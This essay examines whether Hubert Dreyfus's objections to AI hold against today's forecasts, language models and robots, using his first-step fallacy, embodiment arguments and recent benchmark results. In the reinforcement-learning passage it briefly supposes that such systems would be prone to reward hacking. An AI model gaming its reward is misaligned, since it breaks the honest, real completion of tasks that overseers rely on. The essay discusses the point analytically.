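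A critic chose these episodes, so they can't show how often early success leads nowhere. Dreyfus's 1965 survey also describes Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which beat a former Connecticut champion, and later checkers programs beat all human players. Chess is a stronger counterexample to Dreyfus's argument. In 1972 he called Simon's predictions, including the one about chess, an example of Bar-Hillel's fallacy. Yet chess programs reached world-champion level largely by using the same methods on much faster machines. Simon underestimated how much improvement was still needed, as Bar-Hillel would have said, but he was right that chess programs were progressing toward that level.

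### The argument in steps

Applied to a forecast, the argument goes like this:

1. A forecaster has watched a measure rise and expects AI to reach the goal when the measure gets high enough.
2. The rise supports this forecast only if the kind of work that raised the measure would, if continued, also lead to the goal.
3. The measure could have risen in the same way even if that work led somewhere else.
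4. So the rise doesn't support the forecast without some further reason to think that the measure and the goal lie on one path.

The argument applies to the claim that a model with a time horizon of 167 hours on tasks like METR's would be AGI, or close to it. It doesn't affect the prediction that a model will reach that horizon, because in that case the measure and the goal are the same.

Step 2 is a little too strict. Early success attracts money and talented people, who may find another route to the goal. Dreyfus himself pointed out that people did eventually turn lead into gold, three hundred years after the alchemists, once they had stopped trying to do it with chemistry and understood the atomic nucleus. In the meantime, chemists made use of the alchemists' ovens and retorts. But nobody could have predicted the date of the discovery by extending a chart of the alchemists' progress, so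 the objection gives a reason to hope the goal will be reached but doesn't support the forecast.

### Slowing down and heading the wrong way

This argument is different from the claim that growth will level off in an S-curve. If progress is going to slow, a forecaster can allow for it with a longer doubling time or a ceiling, and later data will show whether the allowance was right. But if the research is heading in the wrong direction, the curve may keep rising forever without the research reaching its goal, so looking for signs of a slowdown won't reveal the problem.

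Alchemy is a better comparison than the monkey. The tallest known tree is about 116 meters high, so a chart of climbing records would flatten out and show that climbing had a limit. But an alchemist could have distilled twice as much mercury every year without coming any closer to making gold.

Here is an invented example with numbers. Two translation programs start with the same dictionary, which lacks 10% of the words they meet. Each doubling of the dictionary halves that share. A typical sentence has ten words, one of which, like "pen", has more than one meaning. Program A always picks the commonest meaning and is right 70% of the time. Program B starts out equally bad at this but learns from examples, and its error rate also halves with each doubling. After n doublings, the share of sentences they translate correctly is

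A: (1 − 0.1/2ⁿ)¹⁰ × 0.7

B: (1 − 0.1/2ⁿ)¹⁰ × (1 − 0.3/2ⁿ)

| Doublings | Size of dictionary | Correct sentences, A | Correct sentences, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 24% | 24% |
| 1 | 2 | 42% | 51% |
| 3 | 8 | 62% | 85% |
| 6 | 64 | 69% | 98% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 70% | 99.9% |

Suppose the goal is 95%. Program B reaches it at the fifth doubling, but Program A never does, however many times its dictionary doubles. On a logarithmic chart of dictionary size, both programs produce the same straight line. A forecaster who predicted good translation once the dictionary reached 32 times its original size would be right about B and wrong about A.

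This mistake is tempting because Program A's early gains were real. Its share of correct sentences more than doubled over three doublings, because missing words were the main problem at first. Bar-Hillel had similarly said that researchers quickly solved many problems in the first years of machine translation, but that these were the simplest ones.

The two programs do differ in the last columns, which measure the goal directly. A forecaster can therefore address the first-step objection by measuring something closer to the goal. That is why evidence on how well test results carry over to real work matters so much, even though it is messier than a benchmark score.

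### Missing evidence is not evidence of failure

Even if the argument is sound, it shows only that a forecaster has left something out. The goal may still be reachable, and may even be close. Dreyfus accepted this in 1992, when he wrote that the failure of symbolic AI did not prove it impossible and that nobody had found such a proof.

Paul Armer of RAND had suggested that intelligence is a continuum, with machines at the low end and people further along. In 1963 Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman built on this idea, writing that there was no reason to suppose machines would never reach the human level, since nobody had demonstrated an insurmountable obstacle. That may have been true, but the lack of a known obstacle doesn't show that machines can reach that level. Dreyfus answered that the areas of intelligent behavior are discontinuous and that the boundary was near. Neither side could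 prove its view from the programs of the time.

A bad argument that a research programme will succeed doesn't show that the programme will fail, as Rosenblatt's perceptrons illustrate. Dreyfus called the enthusiasm about them a perfect illustration of the fallacy, and it was certainly bad reasoning to expect a machine by the fall of 1963 that could type out any conversation. But neural networks with many more layers, better training methods and vastly more computing power now transcribe speech well, so perceptrons turned out to be an early step towards the goal. In a note to the same book, Dreyfus had allowed that a sufficiently complex network might learn.

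### Success on many different tasks

Step 3 is strongest when there is only one kind of success, especially if the researchers picked the task because it suited their program. It gets weaker when the same system succeeds at many tasks that nobody had it in mind to solve. Bayes' rule shows how much weaker. Let p be the chance of success on a new kind of task if the methods do lead to general ability, and q the chance if they don't. After success on n independent tasks,

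new odds = old odds × (p/q)ⁿ

Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 9% chance (odds of 1 to 10) that the methods lead to general ability. They also think an early success has a probability of 0.9 if the methods do lead there and 0.6 if they don't. One success raises the 9% to only 13%, but ten independent successes raise it to 85%.

The programs of the 1960s did badly by this standard. Minsky admitted that each program worked only on its own specialty and that no one could combine two of them. Today one model can write software, translate a letter and solve a mathematics problem, which is much better evidence of a shared path than anything Simon had in 1957. This is a good reason to give the first-step objection less weight now than it deserved then.

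How much less depends on whether the tasks are independent. If all ten share something that makes them easy for AI, they may count as only two independent tasks, and the probability in the example rises to just 18%. Many of the tasks behind today's charts do have something in common, because a program can score them. METR also found far shorter horizons for visual computer use than for software, which suggests that success doesn't spread evenly. A forecaster who wants to answer Dreyfus should therefore look for success on tasks that differ in the respect that worried him, such as those where someone has to work out what matters before starting.

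In 1992 Dreyfus borrowed a way to judge research programmes from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. A "degenerating" programme begins with impressive results in a limited area, then runs into important problems that its methods repeatedly fail to solve, and its researchers leave when something better comes along. A healthy programme keeps extending to new problems. It takes years to tell which kind a programme is, but the outcome can show that a critic was wrong.

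### Naming the step that will fail

A critic can raise the first-step objection after any success. If a program wins at chess, the critic can say this doesn't show that the research will reach its goal, and can say the same if the program then learns to translate. To make a testable claim, the critic has to say in advance which step will fail.

Nirenburg (1995) quotes Bar-Hillel's forecast that the quality of fully automatic translation, even of scientific text, "will never approach that of qualified human translators". Bar-Hillel thought such quality required knowledge of the world that nobody could feasibly give a machine, and he offered the sentence about the box in the pen as a test. He wanted researchers to settle for partly automated translation, which they already understood, and Asia Times (2020) quotes his complaint that they were waiting for "the real thing".

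His "never" was wrong, since programs now come close to professional translators on a good deal of technical prose. But nobody achieved this by enlarging the 1954 dictionary, which was a step in the wrong direction even though the goal was reachable.

Dreyfus also named steps, though less precisely. His boldest claim in 1972 was that the stagnation of AI suggested there could be no piecemeal breakthrough, meaning that machines would not master any single human skill, such as game playing, in isolation from the others. Deep Blue refuted this for chess by mastering the game without having any other skill.

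As White notes, Dreyfus also held in 1965 that progress in the other fields required success in pattern recognition first. Chess didn't fit this order, because Deep Blue won in 1997, when computers were still poor at recognizing ordinary objects in photographs. Go and translation fit much better. Neural networks made a breakthrough in image recognition in 2012, and in 2016 a program using similar networks beat one of the world's best Go players and Google switched its translation service to neural networks. Being right about two of the three fields is respectable for a forecast from 1965, though three cases are too few to prove much.

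Dreyfus's most important prediction, that no program could handle the open-ended problems of everyday life, is the hardest to test. He limited it to techniques conceivable in 1972, so a defender could make it impossible to refute by saying that any method that succeeds was not conceivable then. That defense is weak for neural networks, because Dreyfus's 1972 book discussed Rosenblatt's.

A critic of today's charts could predict that when test horizons reach 167 hours, agents working alone will still fail most of the week-long tasks that researchers at AI companies give them. Someone who thinks the chart leads to AGI should be willing to predict the opposite. Within a few years, one of these predictions would prove wrong.

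## Does general intelligence need a body?

Dreyfus thought computers would fail at everyday problems because they have no bodies. He argued that people rarely have to search a million facts for the ones that matter, because their needs and bodily skills already shape what they use, avoid or ignore. In his view, a computer without such needs and skills would need rules for applying its rules, then more rules for applying those, without end.

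If he was right, a system that has only read text can't reach general intelligence, whatever its time horizon on software tasks.

### How a body sorts the world

In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007), Dreyfus describes people in a familiar classroom. They ignore the chalk dust in the corners but pay attention to the chalk marks on the blackboard. If the room gets too warm, they feel drawn to open a window, without having to work out that writing "open windows" on the board would leave the windows shut. Dreyfus calls this skilled coping. The person senses that something is slightly off and moves to correct it, as a gallery visitor steps back from a large painting until it looks right.

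Such skills come from practice. In 1972 Dreyfus imagined someone who waves an arm about at random, touches something and finds that this satisfies a need. The person can then "do that again" without using geometry. With more practice, even a tool can become part of the skill. A blind man exploring with a cane notices the objects at its tip, not the changing pressure in his palm.

Dreyfus also thought that human needs differ from the goals a programmer can give a machine. A program's goals can be written as a list, but a human need is often vague until something satisfies it. A man who falls in love comes to need a particular woman he didn't need before, and this new need, which nobody could have listed in advance, changes what matters to him in the rest of his life.

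These are good descriptions of how people experience the world, but Papert's objection still applies, since people's brains could be calculating without them noticing. Dreyfus needed a mechanism that could pick out what matters without searching through facts, and he thought the neuroscientist Walter Freeman had found one in rabbits.

### Walter Freeman's rabbits

A hungry rabbit sniffs around until it finds food. Finding it strengthens the connections between neurons that were active together in the rabbit's olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that first processes smells. The next time the rabbit is hungry and smells something similar, the whole bulb becomes active and then settles into a stable pattern, like a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. Freeman called such a pattern an attractor.

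His model is complicated, but an equation with one variable shows the basic idea. Let x be the state of a very simple brain, and let it change at the rate

dx/dt = x − x³ + b

where b is hunger. With b at zero, any positive starting value moves to 1, which could mean "eat", and any negative value moves to −1, "ignore". A smell only has to push x to one side or the other. If b rises above about 0.385, the "ignore" state disappears and the animal eats wherever x started. Hunger has changed what the smell means without the brain looking up any facts.

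According to Freeman, the pattern in the olfactory bulb corresponds to what a carrot means to the rabbit, not to the carrot itself. Learning a new smell slightly shifts all the other patterns, so the brain has no separate compartments to search. The patterns collapse and form again with every sniff. Dreyfus thought something similar might let people notice that a different situation has become relevant.

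Dreyfus then concluded that even the horse race, where almost anything might matter, no longer seemed a mystery. That is a big leap from the example of a rabbit and a carrot, and it looks rather like the first-step fallacy, though he said that a program based on Freeman's model would still be very far from human intelligence. He also accepted that a digital computer could run such a model, and Freeman had already programmed one.

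### Robots that followed the advice

By then, some AI researchers had taken Dreyfus's ideas seriously. In 1986 graduate students at MIT's AI laboratory, where he had once been unwelcome, invited him to explain why they should read Heidegger. The same year Rodney Brooks published a paper arguing against robots that plan their movements from an internal map. His own robots kept checking their sensors instead, because a map goes out of date when someone moves a chair.

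Dreyfus called this an important advance, but he compared the robots to ants. They responded to a few fixed features of their surroundings and learned nothing, so they never had to discover that something new had become relevant. Such robots were still useful. Brooks later cofounded iRobot, whose early Roomba vacuum cleaners wandered around rooms without a map.

Phil Agre and David Chapman tried another approach with Pengi, a program that played a video game in which penguins kick blocks of ice. Pengi treated each block according to its current role, such as something to kick, and Dreyfus thought this was close to Heidegger's view of tools. But each response followed a rule, and the programmers had decided in advance everything that could matter.

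Dreyfus thought that even a program built on Freeman's model would lack a body like ours, with its needs, pleasures, pains, ways of moving and cultural background, and so couldn't learn to respond to what matters to people. He had already accepted that an artificial agent with a suitable body might be intelligent. In 2007 he allowed that a detailed model of a body inside the program would be enough, but he saw no chance of anyone building one.

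### Three claims about bodies

The claim that intelligence needs a body can mean that a system needs a body to be intelligent, to become intelligent, or only to be intelligent in the way humans are.

The first claim is hard to believe. After a stroke left the French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby almost completely paralyzed, he dictated a book by blinking one eyelid. But he could still feel discomfort, and he had learned to speak and write before the stroke, with a working body.

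Perhaps a body is necessary only for learning. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens so that one could walk around and pull the other in a small carriage. Both saw much the same things, but only the walkers learned to guide their paws by sight. The passengers caught up after about two days of moving freely. This is good evidence that movement helps an animal learn to move, but weaker evidence about thinking. Children with spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that weakens the muscles, may never walk but usually develop normal intelligence. They still have senses, needs and some movement, so their development doesn't show that a mind could develop without any body.

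Dreyfus's argument gives the most support to the third claim. If what matters to a creature depends on its needs and its body, then a machine without our needs and bodies won't find the same things important. It might still be intelligent, and it might learn what matters to us without caring about those things itself, as a vet can learn what frightens a rabbit without having a rabbit's senses. Dreyfus could reply that the vet has felt fear. Whether a system can learn this without any feelings to draw on is partly an empirical question.

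### Moravec's paradox

In 1965 Herbert Simon expected that people would automate flexible thinking long before equally flexible senses and movement. Dreyfus asked what would happen if thinking depended on those bodily abilities. He also pointed out the irony that computers were best at abstract logic, which people had considered uniquely human, and had trouble with abilities we share with animals, such as recognizing patterns.

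The roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar observation in 1988, now known as Moravec's paradox. It is comparatively easy to give a computer an adult's skill at checkers, but very hard to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. He argued that evolution had very little time to work on abstract reasoning but hundreds of millions of years to perfect seeing and moving, which made our brains so good at movement that it feels easy.

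Moravec and Dreyfus agreed that bodily skills are hard for machines, but their reasons lead to different predictions. If these skills are merely harder to build, as Moravec thought, machines could learn to reason and use language first. Dreyfus thought that thinking depends on bodily skills, in which case machines should get stuck until they can move well.

So far, events have favored Moravec. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes rapid gains in language, reasoning, coding and mathematics during 2025, all by models that learned mostly without a body. Backlist's *Anthropic’s Project Fetch* (2026) describes an example of the paradox. Claude Opus 4.7 programmed a robot dog about 20 times as fast as the previous year's best human team, which had help from an older model, but the dog still failed to fetch the ball.

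### Robots in unfamiliar places

Some recent tests show how well learned models can control a body in situations they haven't practiced. Jacobs's *LLMs tried to run a robot in the real world* describes Butter-Bench, a 2025 test in which language models directed a robot vacuum cleaner on office errands. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that the robot maker Figure sent humanoid robots into strangers' homes in September 2026. LiberAI (2026) tested its own robot on tasks that GPT-6 had proposed. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had nine language models control a simulated humanoid.

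| Test | Conditions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Butter-Bench, best model | Errands that needed no hands | 40% (people: 95%) |
| Figure's Helix 2.5 | Three kinds of chore in 30 homes new to the robot | 56% |
| LiberAI's Liber-0 | 60 tasks, without robot demonstrations of those tasks | 36% |
| Artificial Analysis, best model | Ten tasks in changed scenes, after five practice runs at each | 61% |

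The rates aren't comparable because the tasks were different. To tidy a living room in Figure's test, the robot had to put 13 to 15 toys in a basket, taking at most a minute for each. It got no credit for part of a task, and any human intervention for safety counted as a failure. To finish 56% of rooms, a robot needs a 96% chance of success with each of 14 toys, assuming the chances are equal and independent. But if it completed 56% of its chores, a household that asked for three a day would get all three done on only 18% of days.

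LiberAI's robot did worse as tasks got harder, succeeding in 63.5% of attempts at picking things up and putting them down but only 10.5% of attempts at the hardest, longest tasks.

The models had the most trouble with the simulated humanoid's hands. All nine got full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages, but none put any laundry in the washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they placed a total of five dishes in the rack. When they put a box on a shelf, they always pressed it between the robot's palms instead of gripping it with the fingers.

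Robots work more easily in familiar surroundings. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that a Figure robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours at a BMW factory, or about one every 50 seconds. BMW had put up extra barriers and improved the factory's 5G coverage. The factory resembled the micro-worlds of early AI because people had removed many possible surprises.

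Homes present robots with many unexpected situations. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) called doing even simple tasks in new settings the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes a robot that could walk on almost every surface until it encountered a very rough carpet. Its makers then bought many carpets. Dreyfus would have recognized the problem from his example of a horse allergic to goldenrod, since there is always another exception to account for.

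### Whose body has to do the learning?

One interpretation of these results is that machines can learn from people's bodily experience without having bodies. People have written down much of what they learned through their bodies, such as that old milk tastes foul and wet floors are slippery, and a model can learn this from text.

Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* describes a robot that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra directed in a kitchen it had never seen. Someone said they had forgotten their medication and asked the robot to fetch it and throw away the bad carton, but nobody said where the pills were. The robot searched pictures it had taken while exploring, found the right drawer, handed over the pills and threw the carton away. Dreyfus thought a system had to have a body and needs to pick out what matters in this way. But the researchers have shown only two tasks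 in one laboratory kitchen, so it's too early to say how often this works.

Learning from human experience also seems to help with movement. Figure trained Helix 2.5 on recordings of people's everyday activities before teaching it household chores. It succeeded 56% of the time, while an otherwise identical model trained without the recordings succeeded 9% of the time. 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026) reports that the graders didn't know which model they were judging. It also reports that no test task made up more than 1.9% of the recordings, so the robot wasn't simply copying thousands of hours of one chore, such as making beds.

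This takes a lot of human experience. According to Леви, in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, more than 86,000 people a week contribute videos from phones and wearable cameras, adding about 35 minutes of video every second. That is roughly 35 minutes a day per person.

LiberAI found that the kind of recording matters too. In its experiments, a robot learned more from 10,000 hours of data from gloves that track hand movements than from two million hours of web video. Dreyfus could fairly take this as support for his view, since watching someone tie a knot is a poor substitute for feeling how it's done. But people wore the gloves, so the results suggest that a body has to do some of the learning, though it needn't be the machine's own.

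The other reading is that robots still fail where Dreyfus expected them to. In 1972 he thought it would be very hard to get from a robot arm that picks up blocks to one that handles things as people do. Berliner Zeitung reports that GPT-6 Astra, controlling two robot arms, put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but completed a harder task in only 2 of 20. Dreyfus also stressed that skills such as table tennis leave no time for long calculations. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* notes that Astra has to stop for seconds at a time to plan its next movement.

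In an experiment by Artificial Analysis, seven models broke a dish at least once, even though the models knew it was fragile. This seems to support Dreyfus especially well, because someone on his side could say that the models knew a fact about the dish but had no sense of what it means for a dish to break. But the experiment can't separate a lack of concern from clumsiness, since the models could hardly grip anything, and people who care a lot about their dishes break them too.

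Some failures also have more ordinary causes, such as weak control software. In another experiment that Laurente-Ticong describes, Astra stood three bottles upright in 5 of 10 attempts. With better software and the same model, it succeeded in all 10, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4.

The recent failures fit Moravec's explanation better than Dreyfus's. On the RoboDojo benchmark, Understanding Robots found that Astra did very well at tasks that required general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest number, but struggled with precise movements. Specialized robot models had the opposite strengths. If a sense of what matters grew out of bodily skill, a clumsy system should also have done badly at the general-knowledge tasks. The main evidence for Dreyfus's explanation is Butter-Bench, where the best model completed only 40% of the errands even though steering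 a vacuum cleaner takes no dexterity. However, those models date from 2025.

None of these tests checks whether a robot notices something important that nobody mentioned. In Dreyfus's classroom example, people open the window without being asked. A good test would have a robot fold towels while rain comes in through an open window and soaks the bed. If robots that fold well keep folding, Dreyfus's argument about needs will look much stronger.

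How much this matters for AI forecasts depends on which threshold is being predicted. If AGI means a system that can do a great deal of intellectual work, poor grasping is no reason to change the forecast, because that work doesn't require hands. Poor grasping is a good reason to expect a later date for AI that can do every job, though a chart of software tasks can't show how much later. The company 1X is taking orders for a $20,000 home robot, and when a chore is too unfamiliar for the robot, the owner can book a human expert to supervise it remotely.

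## Do Dreyfus's objections apply to neural networks and language models?

Hubert Dreyfus aimed his best-known arguments at programs made of handwritten rules. A language model is instead a neural network, a set of simple connected units. The strengths of the connections start out random, and training adjusts them, example by example, until the network gives the right outputs.

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus discussed the revival of such networks in their 1988 essay "Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain". Symbolic AI was based on the assumption that every area of life has a theory behind it, made of basic elements and rules. The Dreyfuses thought this was false of everyday life. A child who plays with liquids and solids for several years may simply learn how they behave in many typical cases, and a network could learn in the same way. But they also saw a serious problem, and wrote that networks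 might only be getting "a deserved chance to fail".

### What counts as similar?

A network has to generalize, which means responding correctly to new cases of the same type as its examples, but the examples don't determine what counts as the same type. The sequence 2, 4, 8 can continue with 16, if each number doubles, or with 14, if the steps grow by two. People mostly agree on which continuation is natural, but a network that gives the other one may have learned a different rule that fits the examples equally well.

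In his 1992 introduction to *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus illustrated this with a story about the US army. Researchers trained a network to spot tanks hidden in a forest, and it did well until they tested it on new photographs. They had taken the original pictures with tanks on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to detect shadows. Dreyfus gave no source, and the story may be a legend. But in 2016 researchers at the University of Washington produced the same effect on purpose. They trained a program to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow, and it learned to detect snow.

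More examples don't fully solve the problem. Suppose ten yes-or-no features describe each photograph, which allows 1,024 different photographs. Someone labels 1,000 of them "tank" or "no tank". There are still 2²⁴, or about 17 million, ways to label the other 24, all consistent with the examples. Each new photograph is labeled "tank" in exactly half of them. Something besides the examples has to favor one way of generalizing over another.

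Network designers of the time dealt with this by building networks that could learn only certain kinds of generalization. Dreyfus objected that the intelligence was then the designer's, and that the network would fail in any context the designer hadn't thought of. He suspected that a network would need something like a human brain, body, needs and emotions to generalize as people do. In his view, AI researchers therefore had to either put everything people understand just by being human into a symbolic program, or build a machine enough like a human to learn it. He considered the second at least as unlikely to succeed as the first.

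### Learning from human records

A third possibility is to learn from the records that humans leave behind. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT still can't do (but we might do with it)*, find an early example in Deep Blue, which stored 700,000 grandmaster games. When a position had come up before, the program checked which moves grandmasters had chosen and how those games had ended, and sometimes it moved without searching ahead. No grandmaster had to turn a feel for the game into rules, and Martin and Williams argue that Dreyfus overlooked this way of using human skill.

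Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, which reflects what people find similar. People often compare tanks with other vehicles and hardly ever with other things that cast shadows, and a model predicts the next word better if it picks up those groupings. Companies then have people compare answers and train the model to give the kind those people prefer. This training provides some of the "sense of appropriateness" that Dreyfus and Dreyfus thought a network could get only by sharing our needs and desires.

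Dreyfus also underestimated what computers could do with statistics. He estimated that the brain has hundreds of trillions of adjustable connections, and thought the brain could gather statistics on a scale beyond any foreseeable computer. Some language models converse fluently with about a trillion adjustable connections, at most 1% of his figure.

### The old objections, one at a time

The regress of rules is no longer a problem. Most language models use a mechanism called attention, which calculates how much each word should influence the interpretation of another. Take "pen" in Bar-Hillel's story about the toy box. The model compares it with the words before it and gives each a score s, then turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

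weight of a word = e^s / (sum of e^s over all the words)

If "toy" scores 3, "box" 1 and "was" 0, their weights are 84%, 11% and 4%, so "toy" does the most to shift the meaning of "pen" towards "playpen". In a spy story, other words would get most of the weight. The model computes the scores using connection strengths it learned in training, so it doesn't need one rule for when to apply another. In *The Metaphysics We Train*, Shakeri (2026) accepts that attention appears to have solved this part of Dreyfus's problem, but otherwise sides with Dreyfus.

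The objection to treating the world as a collection of independent facts mostly doesn't apply either. Text still enters the model in separate pieces, but what the model does with each piece depends on the others. Dreyfus and Dreyfus pointed out that most units in an early network by Geoffrey Hinton had no meaning that anyone could name, and they took this as a sign that skill might not require a theory. This now looks less clear, because in 2024 Anthropic's researchers extracted millions of features from one of its models, and many matched recognizable concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. But nobody had programmed those concepts into the model, so the finding doesn't vindicate symbolic AI.

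The relevance problem takes a different form with neural networks. In 1992 Dreyfus imagined a baseball manager choosing a substitute batter. The substitute's average is lower than the current batter's, but higher in day games, and lower against left-handed pitchers. The manager can't work out from more statistics which of these matters today. Dreyfus argued that a machine would need separate statistics for every combination of features, and that there would be far too many combinations, as in his horse-race example.

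A neural network doesn't store each combination separately. It fits one set of connections to all its examples, so what it learns from one combination affects its response to similar ones. It can therefore respond to a combination that wasn't in its examples, but it may respond to the wrong feature, as the snow detector did. Dreyfus expected machines to struggle to find the relevant facts, whereas a language model quickly selects some facts but sometimes chooses the wrong ones.

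Another of Dreyfus's objections partly applies to language models. He pointed out that a trained network can't detect when the world has changed so much that what it learned no longer holds, as happened to economic forecasters in the 1973 oil crisis. Most language models still have fixed connections after training, but unlike the networks of 1992, they can use information about a crisis from a document they are given.

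Dreyfus's objection to reinforcement learning has held up best. He called the method a small step in the right direction and was impressed by a program that had learned backgammon by playing against itself. But he objected that someone has to decide what earns a reward. That is easy in backgammon, but ordinary life has no rule for how satisfying each action is, and people rely on their needs and emotions instead. AI companies still have this difficulty, which is why they rely so much on tasks that a program can score. One would also expect reward hacking from a system that gets the reward without having the need behind it.

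### Mathematics and the car wash

AI has now proved famous conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. Hard conjectures belong to the area Dreyfus called complex-formal, where he wrongly expected machines to need a person to choose where to look. But his sharpest claims were about informal problems, where context determines what counts as a good answer. Success in mathematics is much weaker evidence about those problems, because a program can check every step of a formal proof.

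It is hard to say what would count as a test of informal understanding. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell warned against naming a test after the ability researchers hope it measures, because a program that passes a "reading comprehension" test may not comprehend what it reads. She also repeated Dreyfus's first-step argument and criticized the assumption that intelligence is all in the brain.

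The warning is sound, but it can make skepticism impossible to refute. In 2011 Hector Levesque proposed testing common sense with sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large", where the program has to say what "it" refers to. By 2019 language models were answering more than 90% of such questions correctly, and many researchers decided that the test hadn't measured common sense. They may have been right, but a skeptic who says this after every test should say which result would be convincing.

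Two recent experiments tested more directly whether models can tell what is relevant. For a paper presented at a 2025 conference, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added an irrelevant detail to school arithmetic problems. In one, someone picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis. Accuracy fell by about 18 percentage points for OpenAI's o1-preview and by about 66 for the worst-affected model. These models date from 2024, and the experiment didn't include people, who might also think the added detail mattered.

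In February 2026 the software company Opper tested the opposite case, a question that leaves out the decisive fact. It told 53 models that someone wanted to wash their car at a car wash 50 meters away, and asked whether to walk or drive. Only 11 correctly answered "drive", since the car has to be there. When Opper asked each model ten more times, five models were right every time. Of 10,000 people asked the same question, 71.5% got it right.

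Some language models can supply an unstated fact more reliably than a typical person answering an online question. That counts against the view that a system without a body can never do this. But most of the models failed, including some that could write good software, so skill at formal tasks is a poor guide to common sense. The question also became popular online, so later models may have memorized the answer.

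To see how a model copes with the unforeseen, Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its office for about a month in 2025. An employee asked for a tungsten cube and others followed, so Claude stocked metal cubes and sold them at a loss. It also did not accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to under $800. Later that year, newer models with better tools mostly made a profit, though employees could still talk them into bad deals. Dreyfus predicted these kinds of mistakes, but they became less costly even though the models still had no bodies. METR has also found that models are improving, from a low starting point, on tasks that need judgment.

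### Is a computer in the world?

In 2020 the philosopher Ragnar Fjelland argued that Dreyfus was still right, because computers are not "in the world" as people are. Fjelland accepted that AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the best Go players, had a kind of skill that nobody can put into words, but he said this skill was limited to an idealized world of fixed rules. He asked a chatbot whose hand he would be holding if they shook hands, to show that chatbots understood nothing. It called the question dumb and couldn't explain why. Fjelland concluded that computers can't pass the Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone.

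In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a Turing test in which each judge spent five minutes chatting with a person and a program at the same time. Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular character. A related model without those instructions passed much less often. Five minutes isn't long, and Fjelland could say that imitation doesn't require being in the world. If so, a chatbot's failure to imitate people was never good evidence that it isn't in the world.

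More recent papers apply Dreyfus's ideas to the design of language models. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) blames the models' structure for their hallucinations, or confident false statements. In this view, the models reproduce the relations between words but have no world that the words refer to. If that were the whole explanation, models with the same basic design should hallucinate about equally. OpenAI reported in 2025 that its o4-mini got 75% of a set of factual questions wrong, while a small version of GPT-5 got 26% wrong, mostly because it declined to answer about half of them. Training a model to admit ignorance evidently makes a large difference even without giving it a body, though it doesn't show that the model understands what it doesn't know.

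Shakeri makes the subtler claim that a model can be 60% confident in one interpretation and 40% in another, but can't recognize when a situation calls for commitment instead of calculation, because nothing matters to it. This may be true of what goes on inside a model, but it is relevant to a forecast only if it affects the model's work. If it does, models should keep pursuing a goal after a sensible person would have seen that it was the wrong one, and researchers can test for that.

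Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith go further and argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022; second edition 2025) that AGI is impossible. They say that the brain, which produces human intelligence, is a complex system, and that no mathematics can model such a system well enough for a computer to match it. Smith says in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022) that overcoming this limit would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus. According to the university, the two believe that nobody can build a machine to rival even a crow.

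The argument's weak point is its assumption that a machine has to model the brain to match what the brain does. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, moves so chaotically that nobody can predict its path for long, yet it's easy to build a second one that swings just as well. Likewise, an AI doesn't have to predict what a particular person would say next, as long as it says something sensible. The first edition, published three months before ChatGPT came out, also argued that machines would not master human language.

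In *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?*, Stager and Martinez answer Dreyfus's recent admirers with Seymour Papert's distinction between Turing barriers and theory barriers. A Turing barrier is a limit set by mathematical problems that provably no computer can solve, while a theory barrier exists only because people don't yet know how to do something. Stager and Martinez think Dreyfus kept mistaking theory barriers for Turing barriers. Recognizing faces once looked impossible to program, and phones now do it routinely. Landgrebe and Smith do argue for a permanent barrier, but their argument depends on a doubtful assumption.

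Dreyfus himself was more cautious in criticizing neural networks. *Dreyfus on AI* (Sharkey, 2023) criticizes him for being too receptive to them, since he seemed to see no obstacle in principle to modeling a human brain and body. Sharkey thinks intelligence requires conscious acts of insight, and that electrical events can't amount to such acts. But the conjectures that AI has proved are true whether or not any insight was conscious, so forecasters can't use this objection to predict what AI will be unable to do.

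### Would a new paradigm take long?

Critics often fall back on the argument that language models will never become AGI, that AGI needs a new paradigm, and that it is therefore far off. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, is the best-known defender of the first two claims. According to *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), LeCun thinks language models lack grounding, planning and contact with the physical world, and wants systems that learn a model of the world instead. Dreyfus would have sympathized with this view. Gary Marcus also wants a new approach, but his would combine neural networks with the explicit symbols that Dreyfus attacked. Because LeCun and Marcus disagree about what is missing, their agreement that something is missing is weaker evidence than it looks.

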